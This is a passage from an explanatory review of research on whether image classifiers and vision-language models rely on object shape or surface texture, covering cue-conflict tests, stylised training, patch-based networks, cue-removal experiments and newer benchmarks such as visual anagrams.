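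Baker, Garrigan and colleagues describe a follow-up that set overall shape against local contour more cleanly. They trained networks to tell squares from circles, then tested them on squares built from small curved pieces and circles built from small corners. The networks consistently labelled the squares "circle" and the circles "square". These results also make the style-transfer test harder to interpret, because a "shape" answer there may come from a recognisable ear or wheel instead of the whole outline.

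### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the preference for texture came from the network design or from the photographs. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434 and kept the original labels. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a cat might have the brushwork of a landscape painting, so local texture no longer predicts the label well. They used a different style-transfer program from the one that made the test images, so that the results would not depend on a single program.

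An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right label among its top five for 16.4% of the stylised pictures, compared with 92.9% of ordinary ones. The researchers then took a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on stylised pictures. It reached 79.0% on new stylised pictures. Without being retrained on ordinary photographs, it reached 82.6% on them. Networks restricted to small patches did badly on the stylised set, which suggests that classifying these pictures requires information from a wider area.

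After this training, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The same design can therefore favour either shape or texture, depending on its training pictures. The effects on performance were mixed. In the table below, accuracy is the share of ordinary ImageNet photographs for which the network's first answer is correct. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds and names objects in a scene. Corruption error is an average over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and lower is better.

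| Training pictures | Accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network whose later training used only stylised pictures coped better with noise than the ordinary one but worse with blur, so its average corruption error hardly changed. It was also much less accurate on ordinary photographs. The gains in accuracy, detection and average robustness came from mixing both kinds of picture in the later training. *Beyond accuracy* gives a shape bias of 81.4% for the network with no ordinary photographs in its later training, and 20.5%, 21.4% and 34.7% for networks trained with other amounts of stylised data. The networks with the best results therefore still favoured texture, so their gains are hard to credit to a preference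 for shape. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) attributes the robustness to the variety that stylised pictures add to training.

### Augmentation, objective and architecture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith looked for the source of the texture bias in ordinary training. They first checked whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. One of their tests used Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The large letter serves as the shape and the small one as the texture, so the two differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data.

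The largest effects came from augmentation, the random changes that developers make to training pictures to add variety. A standard method keeps only a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. Such a crop often removes most of an object's outline but leaves plenty of its texture. When the researchers always used the centre of the picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%. Geirhos and colleagues measured 42.9% for another trained copy of AlexNet, well above the 28.2% found here with standard crops, so small differences in score between models may not mean much.

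They then added other changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
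| + more frequent changes | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times the training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Unlike the rotation task, these changes more than tripled the number of shape answers. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. One would expect that fall if texture is useful for classifying ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds with similar shapes.

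The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to match two altered versions of the same picture, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. But ordinary training on labelled pictures reached 40.4% with the same alterations, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage over the standard network.

Architecture had some effect too. Among 16 networks with the same training settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias. Replacing convolution with a form of attention, the operation that vision transformers use, made little difference (20.2% against 23.2%). Three networks modelled on the primate visual system had shape biases between 14.9% and 36.7%.

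More recent work also suggests that shape bias depends on the training pictures. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on pictures that started out blurred, faint in colour and low in contrast, and gradually improved roughly as a child's vision does. On a dataset of 1.5 million pictures, shape bias rose from 34% to as much as 90%, close to the average of 88% for children aged four to six. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training (65.0% against 63.0%), so a higher shape bias need not reduce accuracy. The change in contrast contributed most, giving a shape bias of 73% on its own, compared with 41% for the change in sharpness alone.

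### Shape information that the answer does not reflect

A network that labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" may still contain information about the cat's shape. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem, because a stronger cue can hide information that the network could otherwise use. To test for such information, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith held the networks' weights fixed and trained probes on their activity, one to identify the shape in each conflict image and another to identify the texture.

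In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%, where chance was 6.25%. AlexNet itself answered with the shape in only 19.3% of images. In ResNet-50, a probe identified the shape in 66.2% of images just before the network averages its activity over all image positions, while the network itself answered with the shape in 16.3%. The probes' accuracy on shape fell in the final stages of both networks, so some of the shape information is lost close to the output.

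The probes had an advantage over the networks' own final layers, because they learned from conflict images labelled by shape, while the final layers learned from photographs in which texture reliably indicated the label. As with other probes, the results are evidence that the networks contain information about shape, but not that their classifications depend on it.

### Macaques

Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two rhesus macaques on photographs to choose between two object categories, then showed them the conflict images. When shape and texture agreed, the monkeys were right 80% to 89% of the time, depending on the shape. When shape and texture disagreed, accuracy varied widely. It fell to 14% for elephant shapes with chair textures, below the 50% expected from guessing, so something in the images made the monkeys less likely to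 choose "elephant".

This conference abstract covers only two animals and singles out an extreme pairing, so it can't establish how strongly macaques favour texture overall. It does suggest that not all primates that recognise objects well share the consistent human preference for shape. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* provides further evidence from recordings in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area important for recognising objects. Activity there carried information about both cues but grouped pictures by texture more than by shape, about as strongly as artificial networks did. If the human brain is similar, people's preference for shape may arise at a later stage of processing.

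### Preference and reliance

A conflict test gives direct evidence of which cue a classifier's answer depends on, but only for images whose shape and texture disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this preference for one cue from reliance, which is how much the recognition of ordinary images depends on each cue.

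Suppose a network scores each label by adding 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape. When the two conflict, it always chooses the label that matches the texture, so its shape bias is zero. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" gets 5 points. If no other label gets more than 1, the network will still answer "cat" from either cue alone. But if the background gives another label 4 points, removing either cue causes an error. The conflict images have plain backgrounds, so the shape bias would be zero in both cases. A network that labels a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" may therefore still need shape to recognise an ordinary cat.

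## Removing shape or texture, and the dispute over texture bias

Researchers measure how much a classifier relies on a cue by removing or weakening the cue and recording how much accuracy falls. Several groups have used such tests to argue that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are less biased towards texture than the conflict images suggest, or not biased at all. Others maintain that the networks are biased towards texture. The two sides measure different things and don't always define "texture" the same way.

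### Networks restricted to small patches

One way to remove global shape is to build a network that can't use it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, did this by replacing most of the 3-by-3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 filters. The resulting networks, called BagNets, come in three versions, which process a 224-pixel-wide picture in patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A BagNet scores every class from each patch separately, averages the scores, and returns the class with the highest average, so a patch's position in the picture makes no difference. The name comes from "bag of words", a method that classifies a document by counting its words and ignoring their order.

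Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNets on ordinary ImageNet, then did the same with Stylized-ImageNet, their repainted version of it. The table gives the share of pictures for which the right label was among the network's top five guesses.

| Network | Patch width | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
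| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |

An accuracy of 70.0% from patches that span 4% of the picture's width is remarkable, since guessing would give 0.5%. The result mainly reflects ImageNet, where most labels can be predicted without knowing how an object's parts fit together.

But the patches contain more than texture. The highest-scoring patches that Brendel and Bethge found for flamingos showed beaks, and those for "groom" showed the line where a suit meets a neck. The classifier relied on printed text to identify book jackets, which led it to confuse them with T-shirts and websites. For the tench, a large fish, the best patches often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people hold up their catch to be photographed.

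Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks work like a BagNet, which adds up the evidence from separate patches. For a BagNet, a picture of five loose wheels would be better evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. They blanked out patches of a picture one at a time and then all together, and checked whether the separate effects added up to the joint effect. In VGG-16, the effects nearly added up when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. VGG-16 also kept most of its accuracy (79.4%, down from 90.1%) on pictures resynthesised to preserve local statistics while scrambling the layout. Deeper networks, including ResNets, showed stronger interactions between distant patches, and the resynthesis method doesn't work for them. The comparison is therefore good evidence that VGG-16 resembles a bag of local features, but only partial evidence that ResNet-50 does.

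### How much of the picture the texture covers

In the original conflict images, the texture fills the background as well as the object, which may give it an unfair advantage. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested a standard ResNet-50 on the same images with the background replaced. They report the shape bias and the share of images for which the network's answer matched either the shape or the texture. The separate shares below are calculated from those two figures.

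| Change to the images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21.4% |
| Landscape as background | 32% | 26% | 41% | 55.2% |
| White background | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 50% | 7% | 43% | 87.7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 38% | 5% | 57% | 89.1% |

The network gave three times as many shape answers once the background was white, so leaving out the "neither" answers doesn't fully explain the higher score. But a white background gives the object a clean outline as well as removing texture. The landscape background is a useful check because it isolates the outline less neatly, and even there the network slightly favoured shape. The score can be misleading, since in the last row it rose although the network named the shape less often.

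Wolff and Wolff also trained an 18-layer network on artificial pictures, each containing two of ten simple features (three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles), and tested it on new pairings. The network preferred features that occupied more pixels, and its ranking reversed when the researchers swapped the sizes of the large and small features. With pixel counts matched, they found no preference for shape, texture or colour. This fits the earlier account of availability, in which a network can favour a large cue over an equally predictive small one.

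Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, reached a similar result with a test adapted from child psychology. They showed a network an anchor picture, one with the same shape and one with the same texture, then checked which of the last two produced internal activity closer to the anchor's. As they faded the background to white, every model chose the shape match more often. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 went from choosing it 2% of the time to slightly more than half the time.

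ResNet-50s with random weights also chose shape fairly often throughout. These untrained networks can't have learned anything about objects, so a preference for shape on this test isn't evidence of a learned concept. Tartaglini and colleagues suspected that the untrained networks were responding to overlapping pixels, since the anchor and its shape match had the same outline in the same place. When they moved the objects to random positions, the models' preferences varied more, but the models still favoured shape.

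### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, repeated the objection about backgrounds and added two more. The "texture" in a conflict image often includes colour and pieces of contour, so a texture answer may be a response to those instead. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

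Their alternative was to take ordinary photographs and weaken one cue at a time. They used four alterations:

- **Three-by-three shuffle.** They cut the picture into nine tiles and rearranged them, to disrupt what they call global shape.
- **Six-by-six shuffle.** They did the same with 36 tiles, to disrupt local shape.
- **Smoothing.** A bilateral filter blurred fine surface detail while largely preserving strong edges, to suppress texture.
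- **Greyscale.** They removed the colour.

The experiment used about 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Twenty people saw only one version of each picture, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose from written category names or clicked "not clear". A network's answer counted only if the network gave that category a probability above 0.5. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each observer kept.

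| Observer | Three-by-three shuffle | Six-by-six shuffle | Smoothing | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (trained on captioned pictures) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The six-by-six shuffle reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by far the most, while smoothing reduced it by only a fifth. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The probability threshold doesn't explain the difference. If the highest-scoring category counts as the answer whatever its probability, the network keeps 36% of its accuracy after the shuffle and 84% after smoothing. A few unusual categories don't explain it either, because the shuffle reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in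 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exceptions included zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls, which people might also recognise by a repeated pattern.

The alterations differ in strength, which makes the comparison between the two cues less secure. Burgert and colleagues measured how much shape and texture each one removed from 800 photographs, using edges to measure shape, and local contrast and fine detail to measure texture. The six-by-six shuffle removed 82% of the shape and none of the texture, while smoothing removed 48% of the texture and 20% of the shape. A filter that removed four-fifths of the texture without harming the edges might have hurt classification much more than smoothing did, but none of the filters they tried could do that. A box blur removed 81% of the texture but also 64% of the shape.

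Shuffling also draws a grid of false edges across the picture. The researchers tested the effect of these edges by pasting only the grid lines from a shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an eight-by-eight grid, the lines alone cut the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, and the full shuffle cut it to 7%. Roughly half of the loss could come from the lines, although they also interrupt some real contours. With a four-by-four grid, the lines explained less of the loss, as accuracy was 81% with the lines alone and 55% with the full shuffle.

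People and networks saw the same altered pictures, so comparing them avoids the problem of unequal strength. On the six-by-six shuffle, people scored 76% and networks 28%, but better training closes much of that gap. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because modern training methods cut out or replace parts of pictures, which somewhat resembles shuffling.

The human results also cast some doubt on the idea that people depend on global shape. People almost always choose shape in conflict images, yet they lost only about 3% of their accuracy when the nine large tiles were shuffled. A tile 75 pixels wide can hold a dog's whole face, which is enough to recognize a dog.

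### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images, using five datasets of each kind. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the score on unaltered images.

On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, while smoothing and greyscale reduced it little. When only one cue remained, networks did best with shape, worse with texture, and barely better than guessing with colour.

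Medical networks depended much more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Smoothing had a moderate effect on slides of tissue and blood cells but little effect on pictures of skin lesions or retinas. The retina result is hard to interpret because the network classified only 58% of the unaltered retina pictures correctly.

For satellite and aerial images, smoothing caused large drops in performance on all five datasets, greyscale caused noticeable ones, and shuffling mattered less than for everyday photographs. Pretraining the network on ImageNet reduced the drops from smoothing and greyscale by up to 20%, so what it learned from photographs partly carried over.

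These differences are evidence against a fixed preference built into the network, since the design was the same each time. Texture and colour can also be legitimate evidence here, since a ploughed field or a residential district is largely repeated pattern, and pathologists look at colour too. But a removal test can't distinguish colour that comes from the disease from colour that comes from one laboratory's equipment, because removing colour lowers accuracy in both cases.

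### Showing each cue alone

Kim and colleagues also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each conflict image. People got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. These figures support the earlier suspicion that people chose shape partly because many of the textures were hard to recognise.

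The researchers also found a problem with how the test handles a network's answers. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 labels, but the conflict test counts only those that belong to its 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test may record "cat" and wrongly count the network as having recognised the shape.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries, cheetahs and honeycomb. There are 300 pictures for each. A shape picture has white contours on black. To make a texture picture, the researchers cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80.

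The score for each picture is 1 divided by the correct label's rank among all of the network's labels, and the network's overall score is the average over all pictures. A network that ranked the correct label first, second and hundredth on three pictures would score (1 + 1/2 + 1/100)/3, or about 0.50. Its ordinary accuracy would be 1/3, because accuracy counts second and hundredth place as equally wrong.

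| Network | Shape score | Texture score | Shape bias on the older images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29% |

On this measure, ResNet-50 uses the two cues about equally well. Separate scores also show changes that do not appear in the ratio. Widening a BagNet's patches from 9 to 33 pixels raised its shape score nearly fivefold but did not change its shape bias on the older images. In adversarial training, developers train a network on pictures altered to provoke errors. One strong version raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the older images to 74% but lowered its shape score to 0.43.

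Kim and colleagues conclude that, among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those more accurate on ImageNet tended to score higher on both shape and texture. They also conclude that, among convolutional networks of different designs, those whose units draw on a larger area of the picture tended to score higher on shape and lower on texture.

They validated the benchmark partly by checking that it gave the results they expected. As expected, training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised the relative shape score, and adversarial training left it unchanged. They judged the tests by Tartaglini's and Burgert's groups inadequate by the same standard. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the expectations could be wrong. When they tried categories with less distinctive shapes or textures, most of the expected effects were no longer statistically significant.

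ResNet-50's near-equal shape and texture scores also come from different objects. The network identified hourglasses from their contours about as well as strawberries from their surfaces, but this doesn't show which cue it would use to recognise a cat when both are present. REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network can use one cue on its own, not its preference between cues or its reliance on either.

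### Textured squares and circles

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) defends the original claim. Kayyam accepts that background texture distorts the conflict test, but objects that Burgert's alterations leave some of each cue behind. Kayyam proposes a simple dataset of pictures 28 pixels wide, in which every square has stripes and every circle has dots, so either shape or texture is enough to solve the task. The shapes vary randomly in size and position on a plain background, and there are 5,000 training pictures.

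Kayyam trained four kinds of network from scratch, ten times each: a convolutional network, a vision transformer, a multilayer perceptron (a plain network whose design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours) and a convolutional network modified to keep fewer units active. All four were almost perfect when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam put dots on the squares and stripes on the circles, accuracy as judged by shape collapsed because the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and removal tests agreed here.

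Kayyam argues from this that texture bias is built into convolution. Small filters favour local detail, and pooling, the step that merges neighbouring responses, discards the exact positions that define a shape. Kayyam thinks more data won't fix this and new designs are necessary. He offers the modified network as a proof of principle, since it followed texture less without changing the training data. But the improvement didn't carry over to textured versions of two standard sets of small images.

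The experiment shows clearly that texture can outweigh shape even when it is confined to the object. The argument about convolution is weaker, because texture alone beat shape alone in a comparison that included the multilayer perceptron, which has no convolution or pooling. The texture-only pictures were also filled from edge to edge to avoid revealing an outline, which gives texture the same advantage in area that critics found in the original conflict images.

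Convolutional networks have given different results on other simple pictures. Hermann and Lampinen's networks favored shape over texture, Wolff and Wolff's favored neither once the pixel counts matched, and those that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained could learn shape at least as easily as texture. Convolution may well make texture easy to extract, but whether a network favors texture also depends on which shapes and textures the experimenter picks and how large they are.

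### How preference and reliance come apart

The two-feature classifier from the section on training shows how a conflict test and a removal test can both be right. It learned a weight of 0.3 for a surface feature of size 3 and a weight of 0.1 for a concept feature of size 1. Its answer is correct when the weighted sum of the two features is above zero.

| Test | Surface part | Concept part | Total | Answer |
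|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | correct |
| Cues conflict | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | follows the surface cue |
| Surface cue removed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | correct |
| Concept removed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | correct |

Suppose a classifier always follows the surface cue when cues conflict, but loses no accuracy when that cue is removed. A test of preference would find a complete bias towards the surface cue, but a test of reliance would find none.

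On a slightly different set of test pictures, the two measures give opposite results. Suppose the surface cue is already missing from 30% of the pictures, as when a cat is too far away for its fur to be visible. The classifier still gets these right, with a total of 0.1. Removing the surface cue from every picture therefore leaves accuracy at 100%. Removing the concept from every picture leaves neither cue in that 30%, so the classifier has to guess there and accuracy falls to 85%. By this measure the classifier relies more on the concept, although it follows the surface cue whenever the two conflict. Reliance therefore depends on the test pictures as well as on the weights, as in the earlier example of a misleading background.

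A standard ResNet-50 could favour texture when an image's shape and texture conflict, yet lose little accuracy when smoothing weakens the texture of ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested which cue networks prefer in such conflicts, and Burgert and colleagues tested how much networks rely on each cue, so the second result doesn't refute the first. It does undermine a common reading of the first, that such networks recognise ordinary objects by texture alone.

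### Local shape or texture

Part of the remaining dispute is about words. Shuffling a 224-pixel-wide picture in a six-by-six grid leaves tiles about 37 pixels wide, close to the 33-pixel patches of the largest BagNet. Burgert and colleagues say that this shuffle disrupts "local shape". Geirhos and colleagues, discussing BagNets, took success with patches of this size as a sign that "local textures" are enough to classify ImageNet. Both groups describe the contents of a small square of the picture, which may include fur, an eye, a beak or the edge of a cup.

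The six-by-six shuffle would disrupt even a BagNet, which ignores where its patches lie, because it would cut through nearly all of them. A 33-pixel patch fits entirely inside a 37-pixel tile in only 5 of 37 positions across and 5 of 37 down, or about 2% of the time. A ResNet-50 that used nothing larger than 33 pixels could therefore also do badly on this shuffle, so ResNet-50's drop to 28% isn't evidence that it combines parts into a whole. With the larger tiles of the three-by-three shuffle, about a third of such patches would stay intact, and ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy.

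The two sides are closer on this point than their papers' titles suggest. In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam attributes part of the dispute to confusing sensitivity to local contours with an understanding of global shape, and describes most evidence for shape bias as reliance on local fragments. Burgert and colleagues also conclude that standard networks depend on local fragments, but they count this as shape. Both accounts are compatible with a network that makes little use of how an object's parts are arranged. To test that directly, an experimenter has to keep the parts intact and change only their arrangement.

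The definitions differ in other ways too. Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes, as in their picture packed with bottles, while Kim and colleagues count any distinctive part that doesn't repeat as shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) still describes networks as more biased towards texture than people are, but points out that shading and internal contours also convey shape, and that many tests have used only the outline.

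Agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle whether a network uses the concept its label names. BagNets used beaks to identify flamingos and anglers' fingers to identify tench. Both features are local shapes, but only the beak has anything to do with being the animal named by the label.

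## Comparing many vision models, from early networks to vision-language models

Most of the networks in the dispute over texture learned from ImageNet alone. Later models, which learned from many more pictures and often from text too, name the shape in conflict images much more often. The best of them can also recognise an animal from the arrangement of its parts, which ResNet-50 seldom can. These models still tend to get different pictures wrong than people do, and their shape bias depends a good deal on how sharp the test pictures are.

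### Shape bias since ResNet-50

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier findings that vision transformers have a higher shape bias than convolutional networks, and that training on captions raises it further. CLIP, the best-known model trained this way, learned to match pictures with their captions. It classifies a picture by finding the category name that fits it best.

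| Model | Released | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 22% |
| CLIP (a large vision transformer) | 2021 | about 60% |
| Imagen, used as a classifier | 2022 | 99% |
| ViT-22B (a transformer with 22 billion weights) | 2023 | 87% |
| Vision-language models | 2023–2024 | 53–74% |
| People | | 96% |

A vision-language model joins a vision network, often CLIP's, to a language model so that a user can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov and colleagues showed such models the conflict images and asked which of 16 lettered options fitted best. The models' average shape bias was 61.6% on this task and 63.9% when they wrote short captions instead.

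These scores reflect a real increase in shape answers. On the multiple-choice task, the models named either the shape or the texture in 78.9% of images on average, so roughly 49% of their answers matched the shape and 30% the texture. For ResNet-50, 14% of answers matched the shape and 52% the texture. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, leaned more towards texture than most of the others and refused to answer about a tenth of the questions.

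### Blurred test pictures

Imagen, a model built to generate pictures from text, scored 99%, which suggested that learning to generate pictures might lead to more human-like vision than learning to label them. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 pixels wide before processing it, removing fine detail.

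When Wolff and colleagues shrank the test pictures to 64 pixels and enlarged them again, the shape bias of an open version of CLIP rose from 60% to 91%. With a moderate blur, it reached 96%, the same as people's. Even an ordinary 101-layer ResNet reached 80% on blurred pictures, with no extra training. Losing detail is therefore enough to produce a score close to Imagen's. Generative training might still contribute something, since Wolff and colleagues didn't test Imagen itself on sharper pictures.

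Results are also mixed for networks trained both to classify images and to model what images look like. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), such networks adjusted a conflict image to make it more probable. Some moved the image towards its texture and others became more biased towards shape, depending on the balance between the two training aims.

Some of the human preference for shape may come from the short viewing time rather than from what people mean by "cat". People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and at such short exposures the eye and early visual processing pass on little fine detail. The blur that worked best in the blur experiment roughly matched measurements of this loss.

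### Steering answers with a prompt

Gavrikov and colleagues compared the shape bias of 11 vision-language models with that of the models' own vision networks. The models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher than their networks'. Only four of the 11 differences were statistically significant, but the models and their networks also often gave different individual answers. These differences suggest that the models do not simply pass on their vision networks' choices.

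They then asked the models specifically for the shape or for the texture. They also had a separate language model write prompts and use the resulting scores to write new ones. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the prompts moved the shape bias between 49% and 72% with little change in how often it named either the shape or the texture. Because the search used the test images themselves, the prompts might have a different effect on new images. Prompts asking for texture generally had more effect than prompts asking for shape. Instructions had a limited effect on people too, since those told to report texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

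The vision network's output must therefore contain information about both cues. The wording of the question affects which cue determines the answer, so a vision-language model's shape bias depends on the question as well as the model. The three models whose probabilities the researchers could read gave nearly all the probability to a single option. For one of these models, the shape and the texture were the two most probable options in only 17.7% of images. Much of what the vision network detected did not show up in the answer.

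### Two animals from the same parts

A conflict image can't show whether a model recognised a whole cat or only an ear. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles. The tiles form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

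They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the program did the following:

1. It estimated what noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf.
2. It rearranged the tiles and estimated what noise to remove to make the new arrangement look more like an elephant.
3. It put the tiles of the second estimate back in their original places, combined the two estimates and removed that noise.

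The result was 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal. A model scored a point only if it named both animals in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. Knowing which tiles are present can't help, because both pictures in a pair contain the same ones.

| Model | Learned from | Pairs with both animals right |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | labels, using small patches only | 5.5% |
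| ResNet-50 | labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | pictures without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | pictures and captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | pictures and captions | 77.8% |

The best of the 86 models came close to the human score on the test. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are the most informative pair, because they have similar designs and are about equally accurate on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). Their scores on the test evidently differ because of their training, but they had both different data and different objectives, so the comparison can't separate the effects of data and objective.

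A model might still do well using only small features that appear where two tiles meet. BagNets could use such features, and they did badly. But a BagNet's patches are at most 33 pixels wide and each tile is 64, so this control doesn't rule out that other models use larger fragments, such as a face formed by two neighbouring tiles.

Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2, which processes a picture in patches 14 pixels wide. When they limited each patch to information from patches one or two steps away, the score collapsed, especially when they did this in the middle layers. Limiting each patch to information from more distant patches made little difference. They conclude that the model depends on long-range interactions, but one tile is at least four patches wide, so "long-range" here includes interactions within a single tile. The experiment is good evidence that the model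 combines information across the picture, but not that it needs the whole outline.

A comparison of internal activity supports the same conclusion. In ResNet-50, two pictures made from the same tiles produced more similar activity than two pictures of the same animal, up to and including the final layer. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures of the same animal produced more similar activity, and sharing tiles no longer had an effect.

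Shape bias correlated only moderately with scores on the anagrams (0.64). Stylised training, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units all raised shape bias but improved the anagram score little or not at all. When Doshi and colleagues removed the texture from the background of the conflict images, leaving it only inside the object, the shape-bias scores of the 86 models rose consistently and substantially. For ordinary networks, this change raised the score about as much as stylised training does on the original images. A model's shape bias can therefore rise without the model getting better at putting parts together.

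### Training on a simulated childhood

Lu and colleagues, who raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 90% by training it on pictures that gradually improved, based their schedule on measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. In one version, each pass through the training pictures stood for two months of life. To simulate weak contrast vision, they split each picture into its spatial frequencies and deleted those below a certain strength. They lowered this cut-off as the simulated child grew.

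Shape bias was already high at a simulated age of about 20 months and stayed fairly stable as the pictures improved. When trained on the same levels of blur, colour and contrast in random order, the network gave fewer shape answers, particularly in the middle and later parts of training. The benefit therefore didn't come only from training on more varied pictures. The method also raised shape bias in eight other network designs.

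They then tested the models on pictures of natural scenes whose contents form a hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on stylised pictures did so in 14.3%. The version of their own network with the strongest shape bias reached 36.2%, although the test was quite unlike its training. Much larger models scored lower, including Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%). Although that network's shape bias was nearly human, it still missed almost two-thirds of the hidden shapes, which people find easily.

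### Guidance from language

A label such as "waterbird" identifies which training pictures belong together, but not what they have in common. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could supply some of this missing information. They used two methods, mostly with 18-layer networks.

In explicit guidance, a language model turns a description of each class into a list of numbers. Training then adds a penalty,

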